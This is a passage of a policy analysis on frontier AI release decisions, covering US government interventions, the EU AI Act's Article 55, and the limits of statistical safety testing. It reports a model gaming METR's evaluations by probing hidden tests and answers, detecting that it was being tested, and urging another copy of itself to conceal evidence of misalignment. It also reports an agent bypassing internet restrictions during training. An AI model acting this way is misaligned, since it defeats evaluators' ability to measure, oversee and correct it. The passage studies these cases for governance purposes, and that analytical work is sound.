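TechSpot says reports attribute the request to concerns in the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, says the government approved access customer by customer, and *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number of approved organisations at around 20. TechSpot found the eligibility criteria unclear. The government hasn't published them or the test OpenAI had to pass before a wider launch.

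No publicly known law or order required OpenAI to wait. But the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the request carried an implicit threat, because officials made it two weeks after imposing export controls on Anthropic. The think tank notes that on 8 July, 12 days after OpenAI's original date for the broad launch, Axios reported that the government had given it a "green light".

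It's unclear what changed in the model itself. In their report on the Bessent plan, Eastland and Cook wrote that OpenAI had made "significant changes" to Sol at the government's request, but didn't say what they were. OpenAI attributes only the limited preview to the government. It describes extensive work on Sol's safeguards, including 700,000 GPU hours of automated searching for jailbreaks, but presents this as its own decision. The "significant changes" may therefore have been to the launch, or OpenAI and the government may have agreed on technical changes and kept them private.

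OpenAI's own rules would have allowed a broader release. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but didn't produce a complete, working attack, so OpenAI judged that it hadn't reached the "Critical" cyber level in the company's safety framework. The government may have wanted a larger safety margin or time to use Sol itself. According to TechSpot, officials believed a staggered release would help intelligence agencies find threats before criminals and hostile governments got the model.

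OpenAI accepted the delay as the quickest way to a general release but said this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default". It complained that the restriction kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. Eastland and Cook report that both companies thought the government's actions were excessive for the safety problems it had identified.

The delay to GPT-5.6 came closer to a deployment gate than the suspension of Fable 5 did, because the government decided who could use the model before its public release. But a White House official told CNBC that the administration doesn't provide approvals for companies' releases (reposted in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The denial is legally accurate, since OpenAI didn't need permission, but it's hard to reconcile with the reports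 that officials approved customers one at a time.

### The unpublished framework

The same CNBC report, from 17 July, said that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and agencies would get access to future frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen the early users. On 3 August an official said that the framework required by the June order was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still not public on 10 September. It was still not public on 13 October, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare.

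Outsiders know about the framework mainly from leaks. *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), a summary of Axios's reporting by the conservative outlet The Blaze, says the framework covers closed models with capabilities that could threaten national security. The government examines a model in a secure environment for 30 days, during which even the developer's employees have limited use of it. The framework and the tests are classified.

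Open-source models are exempt, according to the same account. The exemption would spare small developers and researchers a 30-day wait, but it would exclude the releases that are hardest to reverse.

Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large developers have read the framework, that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wants it published. A company that knows how officials will judge its model can prepare for the review during training, while a newcomer would have to guess at the criteria.

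The government has a reasonable case for keeping some of this secret. If the exact test questions were public, a company could train its model to do well on them, and foreign intelligence services could learn which abilities worry US officials. But the government could keep the questions classified and still publish the deadlines, the grounds for holding a model back, and how to challenge a decision.

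Adam Conner, who also wrote the Lawfare article, argues in his Center for American Progress paper that no single step created a licensing regime but that the steps together amount to one. The government determines the standard, the early users and the release date, he writes, and companies that resist have seen what happened to Anthropic. As an example of misuse, he says a president could secretly approve the Republican Party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democrats. Conner has no evidence that this has happened, and his think tank is close to the Democrats. But Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute has a similar worry. He told The Register that the government's role in choosing partners could be used against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware.

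Anthropic was already one of those companies. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. That dispute doesn't prove that the June directive was retaliation, and the Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have done the same. But because the government hasn't published a standard, neither side can show whether officials treated Anthropic fairly.

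"De facto licensing" is a good description of what happened to GPT-5.6 between 26 June and 8 July. It's harder to say whether the term also fits the framework finalized in August, because the public doesn't know what happens to a company that declines the review or does badly in it.

### The White House accord and what has followed

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and biological threats, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee review its compliance.

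Trump called this "self-policing", and the accord gives officials no part in the decision to release a model. It's therefore closer to documented self-assessment than Article 55 is. Breaking the accord also carries no fine, unlike breaking Article 55. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) suggests the accord could still have some legal effect, because such commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct. After an accident, a victim's lawyer might ask why a company had no outside auditor when its six largest competitors had promised to hire one.

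Officials met the companies again on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold the first board committee meetings by then. None of these dates depends on a particular model's release.

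The administration may add binding duties. On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy and gave it 120 days to make recommendations, so they are due by about 1 February 2027. Its head, Jay Clayton, said the government should be "the cop on the beat" and that the task force was considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He was responding partly to news that Anthropic's AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. Article 55 already requires reports of serious incidents, though the incomplete visa applications probably wouldn't qualify.

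Congress could also replace the improvised system with a law. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. The form this will take is still unclear.

### What Europeans experienced

European users lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at the same time as everyone else. On 14 June the European Commission said it was assessing the practical consequences and that such measures shouldn't discriminate against partners (Reuters, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*). The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) treated the suspension as a sign that foreign governments' power to cut off digital services, often called a kill switch, was becoming normal.

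The Commission had to negotiate with the White House as well as with Anthropic. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the export controls also cut off ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA may have had little access to lose then. According to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026), the Commission said on 1 July that Anthropic's invitation to the agency had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access". ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September.

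No public account shows that Article 55 affected the availability of either company's models. Its duties already applied to new models, but the Commission couldn't order a recall or impose a fine until 2 August, a month after Fable 5's return. The limit on GPT-5.6 also came from Washington, so a European company that wanted to join the preview depended on American officials. Europeans did benefit, since Fable 5 returned with the new classifier everywhere.

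The Commission couldn't have restored Fable 5 even if it had considered the model's original safeguards good enough. The AI Act lets the Commission take a model off the EU market, but it doesn't let the Commission make a foreign government allow a model onto that market.

### Stopping a release without rules, and rules without a stop

The table sets the two American interventions beside the EU's current rules.

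| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | A model under Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export controls | None published, a government request | The AI Act |
| Published criterion | None | None | Duties to assess and reduce risk, but no official limit |
| Who decided on access | The Commerce Department | The administration, customer by customer | The provider |
| When officials stepped in | Three days after release | Before general release | Normally after release |
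| Length of the interruption | 19 days for Fable 5 | 12 days until the reported green light | No waiting period |
| Known changes | A new classifier and promises to the government | A limited preview; other changes unspecified | Whatever the provider decides is needed |

The American government acted much faster than the Commission is likely to. If the Commission had had its enforcement powers on 12 June and had wanted Fable 5 off the market, it would normally have had to give Anthropic at least ten working days to respond, until 26 June. By that date the US had begun to restore Mythos 5. The Commission can move faster in an emergency, but only if the provider appears to have broken the Act. A single jailbreak doesn't prove a breach, because the Code's safety margin allows for some jailbreaks.

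Those steps would have given Anthropic much of what it said was missing in June: written reasons, a chance to answer them before losing its customers, and a court that could overturn the decision. They would also have left Fable 5 on sale in the meantime. Two weeks of correspondence would have been a serious failure if Amazon had found a jailbreak that let anyone attack a power grid, but would have done very little harm with the jailbreak Anthropic describes, which gave users nothing they couldn't get from older models.

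The EU's published procedure makes a decision to withdraw a model easier to follow and to challenge, but neither the EU nor the United States has published how much risk is too much.

Conner's proposals for Congress would bring the American system closer to the European one. He wants the president to have a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a vote in Congress to overturn the restriction. Like the Commission's powers, such a law would normally let the developer decide whether to release a model, without requiring approval for every one, and would let the government step in when it had reasons it could defend in public.

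## Whether model evaluations can support a pass-or-fail decision

Defenders of Article 55 say the EU hasn't published a limit on acceptable risk because nobody yet knows what test score would show that a general-purpose model is safe. If legislators had written a score into the Act in 2024, providers might now be passing an outdated test and presenting the result as proof of safety.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) makes a detailed case for open wording. It compares broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier models safe and secure, with specific rules, such as a duty to test for dangerous abilities by a named protocol. Specific rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends starting mainly with principles, because the risks are poorly understood and developers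 are best placed to invent new safety practices. Regulation should probably become more rule-based over time.

This recommendation requires regulators and third parties to watch closely how companies apply the principles, and governments to urgently build up their regulators' capacity. Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers' incentives don't match the public interest, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Their argument supports Article 55's open wording more than it supports leaving the release decision with the provider, because an official who can judge a company's practices after a release could also judge them before it.

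### Three kinds of criterion

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, but not for AI self-improvement. Testers who apply such a threshold have to draw out the most that the model can do. Success at a dangerous task shows that the model has the ability, but a model that fails may still have it, because the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time, or it may have held back.

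A limit on estimated risk concerns the harm that people can expect once the safeguards are in place. Suppose Tarn, the invented company, may release its model only if it expects fewer than 0.001 serious cyberattacks a year as a result, or one in 1,000 years. A simple estimate is

expected attacks per year = *A* × *q* × *h*

where *A* is the number of malicious attempts to use the model each year, *q* is the share that get past the safeguards, and *h* is the chance that the help obtained leads to an attack that wouldn't otherwise have happened. With 20,000 attempts, *q* at 1 in 10,000 and *h* at 1 in 100, the answer is 0.02, far above the limit. If *h* is 1 in 10,000, the answer is 0.0002 and Tarn may release the model. Tests of the safeguards tell Tarn about *q*, but it has to estimate *A* and *h* from other evidence, such as crime data and expert opinion. Two honest experts could therefore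 accept the same test results and disagree about the release.

The third possible criterion is a judgement on a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given context. Safety cases date from British nuclear regulation in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan). *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed using them for decisions about both training and releasing AI models. A safety case can include capability tests, risk estimates, and evidence about security and monitoring. It needs evidence for every claim its conclusion depends on, and someone has to judge whether the whole argument holds.

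A provider's acceptance criteria under the Code can draw on all three. They differ in how much testing alone can establish, and even safeguard failure rates are hard to measure when failures are rare.

### How many tests a rare failure needs

The calculation that gave 149 clean attempts for a 2% limit under Salvador's certification process works for any failure rate *p* if the attempts are independent. Tarn needs enough clean attempts, *n*, to bring (1 − *p*)^*n* down to 5%. For small *p*, this is close to *e*^(−*pn*), and *e*^(−3) is about 0.05. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* clean attempts is therefore about 3/*n*.

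| Failure rate to rule out | Clean attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million |

If a skilled tester spends 20 minutes on each attempt, 30,000 attempts take 10,000 hours. More than 60 people would have to work full time to finish within the 20 business days that the Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. Automated attacks take far less staff time, but Tarn then needs a reliable way to recognise a success. If its automated grader misses half of the successes, the upper bound doubles to 6/*n*.

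Even a success rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high. If there were 20,000 malicious attempts a year, about two would succeed. That might be tolerable if each success produced a working phishing email, but not if it produced usable instructions for a biological weapon.

### Attackers don't choose at random

The 3/*n* rule works when testers draw each attempt independently from the same population as the attempts people will make after release. Tests of AI safeguards rarely come close to meeting these conditions.

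Suppose Tarn's 30,000 attempts use 300 different attack methods, with 100 small variations of each. If all variations of a method succeed or fail together, Tarn has only 300 independent results. Its upper bound is then 1 in 100, although Tarn can truthfully report 30,000 clean attempts. But small variations don't always produce the same result. Levy and Perl cite research in which minor changes to the form of a request, with no change in meaning, made leading models switch between refusing and complying at rates of 5–20%. Clean results for one phrasing may therefore be weak evidence about another.

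Attackers also learn from failed attempts and can reuse what works. If one unusual phrasing in 10,000 got past the safeguards every time, Tarn's testers, choosing phrasings at random, would measure a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. An attacker who found that phrasing would succeed every time by reusing it, and could post it online for others.

Customers may also use the model in ways the testers didn't, such as connecting it to new tools or giving it much longer tasks. Tarn could add these uses to its next test, but its earlier clean results wouldn't cover them.

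### GPT-5.6 Sol's three scores

Measuring what a model can do is itself difficult, as METR (2026) found when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on a set of software tasks. METR published its results on 26 June, the day OpenAI began the model's limited preview. A 50% time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, so a model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a person ten hours, however quickly the model works (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

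Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic setup. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

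METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the result in two other ways. The last column below shows the outcome under a hypothetical rule that requires special permission to release any model with a time horizon of 24 hours or more.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Permission needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
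| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, and 270 hours is well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest figure would put it far ahead of both.

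Either way of counting can be defended. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, so counting the attempt as a failure makes sense if the aim is to measure useful work. But a regulator worried about cyberattacks might regard the cheating itself as evidence of a dangerous skill, although finding one bug in a test doesn't show that a model could complete a project that takes a person several weeks. If a law set only the 24-hour threshold, whoever ran the test would decide how to count these attempts. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a law would have to cover that too.

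The burden of proof would matter just as much, because both published confidence intervals include 24 hours. With either method, OpenAI could not show with 95% confidence that Sol was below the threshold, and a regulator could not show that it was above it.

METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, based on other benchmark results supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities. It therefore didn't believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. Reaching this conclusion was closer to judging a safety case than to applying a pass mark. It also depended partly on information from OpenAI, which had the right to review and approve the report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result of this review, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation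 as robust formal oversight.

### Models that recognise a test

Some models can detect when they are being tested. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment, though it didn't say how often this happened. A model might behave well because it recognises the test, then behave differently in ordinary use.

This would weaken the statistics. Suppose a model always behaves safely when it recognises a test, which happens a share *r* of the time. Only the other attempts reveal how it behaves in ordinary use, so the upper bound becomes

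3 / (*n* × (1 − *r*))

If the model recognises 90% of the tests (*r* = 90%), 30,000 clean attempts count as only 3,000, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, the clean results give no information about its ordinary behaviour. Testers don't know *r* exactly. They can look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, but the model may recognise a test without writing that down.

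METR found Sol's obvious misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI had detected it and told METR about it, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. The incidents OpenAI shared included attempts by Sol to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says evaluators can't rule this out through traditional pre-release testing, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems. A better score could therefore mean that a model is safer or that it hides its misbehaviour better.

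OpenAI has since proposed a measure of ability that doesn't depend on completing tasks. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, the company recommends basing capability thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of words or word fragments in the text, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word or fragment that came next. A model that gave each correct word a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20, and a lower perplexity means better predictions. Perplexity avoids the scoring problem METR had with Sol, because a model that only predicts text has no task to cheat on.

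But OpenAI hasn't proposed a number for the thresholds. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' progress on perplexity, but outsiders can't verify the values because they come from the company's internal code.

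### Letting doubt count against release

People who want a pass mark can answer that regulators routinely set limits under uncertainty. Levy and Perl give the example of aviation, where the probability that a critical function such as flight control fails may not exceed one in a billion (10^−9) per hour. They also compare the choice to setting a speed limit. Legislators set one without knowing that every driver below it is safe, and they accept the remaining accidents because people also want to travel quickly.

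A regulator could also make doubt count against the model, an approach developers have already used. In safety-case sketches from 2024, Anthropic imagined a model that triggers stricter evaluations because its developers can't rule out a catastrophic ability, even though the model may not have one. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had more evidence of alignment. Under a law that worked the same way, the developer of a model like Sol would need better tests, or safeguards strong enough for the highest plausible result.

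This would stop a developer from benefiting from a bad test, but it would also hold back some safe models. Suppose the law requires 29,956 attempts without a failure, to show a rate below 1 in 10,000. A model with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 is ten times safer than the law demands, yet the chance that it gets through all the attempts is

0.99999^29,956 ≈ 74%

The safer model would fail the test about one time in four. The regulator could instead allow one failure in about 47,400 attempts. This would give the same confidence and reduce the safer model's chance of failing the test to about 8%, but it would require nearly 60% more testing.

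The regulator would also have to count every round of tests. A model with a true rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of getting through 29,956 attempts cleanly. If its developer could repeat the test ten times and submit only the best result, the chance would rise to

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

A pass mark therefore needs a limit on the number of rounds, which the Code lacks, as well as a score.

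A pass mark is therefore possible despite uncertainty, but the choice of what to measure still matters. An aircraft's designers know what flight control has to do and can define a failure. For a general-purpose model, a regulator could strictly limit how many known jailbreaks may succeed and still have no good estimate of what a new jailbreak would allow.

### A proposal for statistical certification

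In April 2026 Levy and Perl proposed a way to combine a public limit with a statistical test. In the first stage, a competent authority chooses the highest acceptable probability of failure, *δ*, and the range of inputs to which it applies. In the second stage, a statistical tool calculates an upper bound on the system's failure rate. The system passes only if the bound is no higher than *δ*. Levy and Perl treat the choice of *δ* as a decision for society that a developer can't make.

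The tool, called RoMA, creates many slightly altered versions of an input, for example by adding noise to a photograph. An image-recognition system gives each possible answer a confidence score, and RoMA records the highest score for a wrong answer on each version. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and uses the curve to estimate how often a wrong answer would cross a set level. An extended version, gRoMA, repeats this for many inputs, combines the results and adds a margin of error. Neither tool needs access to the system's inner workings. On networks small enough for researchers to calculate the exact figure, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of it.

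Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with a camera for automatic emergency braking. The regulator would divide the total risk between conditions such as glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise, giving more weight to conditions the car meets more often:

total risk ≈ Σ *ω*ᵢ × *P*(failure in condition *i*) ≤ *δ*

where *ω*ᵢ is the weight of each condition. This would turn a general goal into a limit for each condition, and a car maker could see which part of its system needed work. But the example is a proof of concept, and Levy and Perl leave certification of a real deployed system to future work.

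They choose a limit of 10^−9, as in aviation, and say a developer can calculate the necessary sample in advance from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound. For 99% confidence, that calculation gives

*n* = ln(100) / (2 × (10^−9)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10^18

A computer that checked a billion images a second would need about 73 years, so the method isn't practical for a limit of one in a billion, though it might work for a looser one.

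RoMA's scope is a greater obstacle for Article 55. It measures accidental errors and leaves out deliberate attacks, and its certificate covers only the range of inputs chosen at the start. Three of the Code's four compulsory risks involve people who may misuse a model on purpose, and the fourth, loss of control, could well begin in a situation outside that range. Even with typing errors, language models' scores often don't follow a normal distribution, and without one the method can't provide a formal guarantee. Its estimates in one such experiment were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true values.

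The Commission could still copy the separation between the two stages. It could publish a limit for a measurable result, such as the success rate of a fixed set of known attacks, and require providers to meet it before release. A pass would show only that the model resists those attacks, so the provider would still have to assess the remaining risks.

### Safety cases before training continues

Safety cases can cover what a single test can't measure. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that a safety case for an AI model would be hard to make as rigorous as one in aviation or nuclear power.

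OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise tests, keeping tamper-proof records of agents' activity, and setting limits beyond which training must stop. These limits would add a checkpoint during training, earlier than most of the release rules discussed so far would apply. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

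OpenAI's own research lead, head of safety and chief scientist would approve the documentation. TheZvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would like the board and technical staff to have a veto too. He calls the guidelines a good aspirational list but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

A safety case can also rest on a false assumption. Earlier that month, OpenAI had relied on a safety case based on the assumption that a model in training couldn't reach the live internet, until an agent did so through a gap in the network restrictions (reported in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*). Several layers of protection help only if they don't all depend on the same assumption. Three safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail together once in 1,000 times if their failures are independent,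 but once in ten if the same flaw disables all three.

By 18 November OpenAI had begun using safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model now needs a safety review to move from research to internal use and then to public release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a board committee may oversee them. Outsiders will examine part of the evidence. According to TheZvi, Apollo Research will assess four claims about models secretly working against their developers:

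- training didn't reward such behaviour;
- demanding tests don't bring it out;
- models haven't attempted it during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo can examine the evidence for each claim and report which questions it couldn't assess. That is more informative than a single score, but OpenAI still decides whether the evidence is good enough.

Under the Code, a Model Report already contains much of what a safety case needs, including the provider's reasons for thinking the risks acceptable. If the AI Office had to accept those reasons before a model could be released, the EU would have an approval step that didn't depend on a numerical pass mark. The lack of an agreed pass mark is therefore a good argument against writing one into Article 55, but a weaker argument against requiring prior approval.

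Providers would find such a gate less predictable than a score, because two officials could disagree about the same argument. Officials would also have to find any false assumption that the provider's own experts had missed, and do so while the provider waited to release the model.

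## What developers did when the release decision was theirs

Article 55 leaves the release decision to the provider, so its effect depends partly on how providers decide. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI withheld or restricted some of their most capable models, although no EU official had ordered them to. That year both companies also disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. This happened before the point at which an approval step would have let a regulator refuse release.

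### Written rules for going ahead

In July 2025 Stelling and colleagues published a comparison of industry practice with the Code's safety and security measures. They searched public documents, such as safety frameworks and model cards, from more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each measure. For most measures they found passages from at least five companies. This suggests that much of the Code describes practices that several developers already claimed to follow. But Stelling and colleagues didn't judge whether any company complied, and a company can write a sentence that resembles a measure without doing everything the measure requires.

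In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, compared the Code with eight companies' policies, dated from April to September 2025. The comparison includes Measure 4.2, under which a signatory may proceed only if it finds a model's risks acceptable.

| Company | Who decides | On what basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, before the decision goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Whether risks and safeguards are acceptable for the model's capability level |
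| OpenAI | The company's leadership, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group; a board committee can reverse the decision | Whether the safeguards are sufficient |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils, which approve a response plan | Whether a model has reached an alert threshold |
| Meta | A leadership team whose members the policy doesn't identify | The risk that remains after mitigation, guided by thresholds |
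| xAI | Not clearly defined | Benchmark thresholds, which expected benefits may outweigh |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba | No public safety framework found | No public safety framework found |

Only some of these policies resemble Measure 4.2. Under xAI's policy, a model's benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark", so a bad result wouldn't necessarily stop a release. xAI has signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter and would have to explain to the AI Office how such a release met its acceptance criteria.

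The companies also differed on whom they would tell about a dangerous result. The Future of Life Institute found no written requirement for OpenAI to notify any outside body if a model exceeded the company's own limit for unacceptable risk. Z.ai, a Chinese developer with no public framework, had a written policy of notifying a regulator.

Both comparisons are about what companies wrote, and some of those documents are out of date. Anthropic, for example, replaced its policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause. Release decisions are better evidence of how companies behave when caution costs them money.

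### Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but didn't offer it to the public. In the model's system card, Anthropic attributed this decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities". It gave access to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a cyber defence programme.

Anthropic's voluntary policy doesn't explain the decision. Anthropic wrote in the card that the restriction "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. The discussion contains two readings. One is that the policy failed to stop a dangerous release, so Anthropic had to improvise. The other is that Anthropic saw a specific threat from hackers, a kind of danger the policy wasn't meant to cover.

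The two readings are compatible. The policy no longer covered cyber operations, so Anthropic could restrict Mythos Preview at its own discretion and could have lifted the restriction without breaking the policy. The system card also includes tests related to the company's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which may have influenced the decision.

Article 55 is another possible explanation. Its duties already applied to new models in April, and a signatory that judged the cyber risk unacceptable couldn't have released the model under the Code. But the Commission couldn't impose fines until August. If no partner in the EU had access, Mythos Preview may not have been on the EU market, in which case most of Article 55 wouldn't have applied.

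Pressure from Washington is a less likely explanation, because the White House's interest in vetting models grew after Anthropic's announcement. Officials may still have spoken to the company privately beforehand.

The restriction also made it harder for European officials to examine Mythos, which suggests that a company withholding a model from the public may also withhold it from the regulator. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that OpenAI used the opportunity in May. While the EU was still pressing Anthropic for access to Mythos, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model that could find and exploit security flaws.

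Nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners. It described the model underlying both as the most capable it had trained. Anthropic had therefore delayed general access to this level of ability until it considered its safeguards good enough. The US government intervened three days after the release.

Another LessWrong post, *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, alleges that Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview well before the company published its discussion of the risks on 7 April. The post bases this on Anthropic's risk update and on partners' testimonials in the Project Glasswing announcement. It anticipates the defence that Anthropic counted only the access it gave to about 40 more organisations on 7 April as a public deployment, and rejects this distinction as unprincipled.

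If the allegation is right, Anthropic published its reasoning later than its policy required. That wouldn't show that it had skipped the assessment. It also wouldn't by itself show a breach of the Code, because the Code's deadline for the Model Report is for sending it to the AI Office.

### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical cyber level in its Preparedness Framework. It had come to this conclusion the night before. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the precautions OpenAI was taking during development, including isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and encrypted model weights.

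By 1 September OpenAI had more evidence, and it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had received this rating.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, but limited access to its strongest cyber functions and added protections against malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that these protections might mistakenly slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

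The release was consistent with OpenAI's framework, which doesn't forbid releasing a Critical model. OpenAI judged for itself whether the safeguards were strong enough. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, described Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

OpenAI's own policy is the best-documented explanation for the limits on Astra, because the company referred to it in each announcement. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave another reason, writing that the Hugging Face incident and rapid progress in its research had made work on monitoring, alignment and containment more urgent. The policy had existed before July, so the incident may have made OpenAI apply it more cautiously.

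The US government may also have influenced the decision, as it did the launch of GPT-5.6. Astra's release came 27 days after OpenAI's first warning, close to the 30 days given in leaked accounts of the government's review framework. This could be a coincidence, and outsiders can't tell whether officials reviewed Astra or asked for the limits.

It's equally hard to isolate the effect of Article 55. The Commission gained the power to impose fines five days before the first warning. If OpenAI uses similar thresholds in its Framework under the Code, its own policy and its commitments to the EU would have called for much the same precautions.

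On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. By contrast, OpenAI had gone ahead with GPT-6 Astra after restricting some functions.

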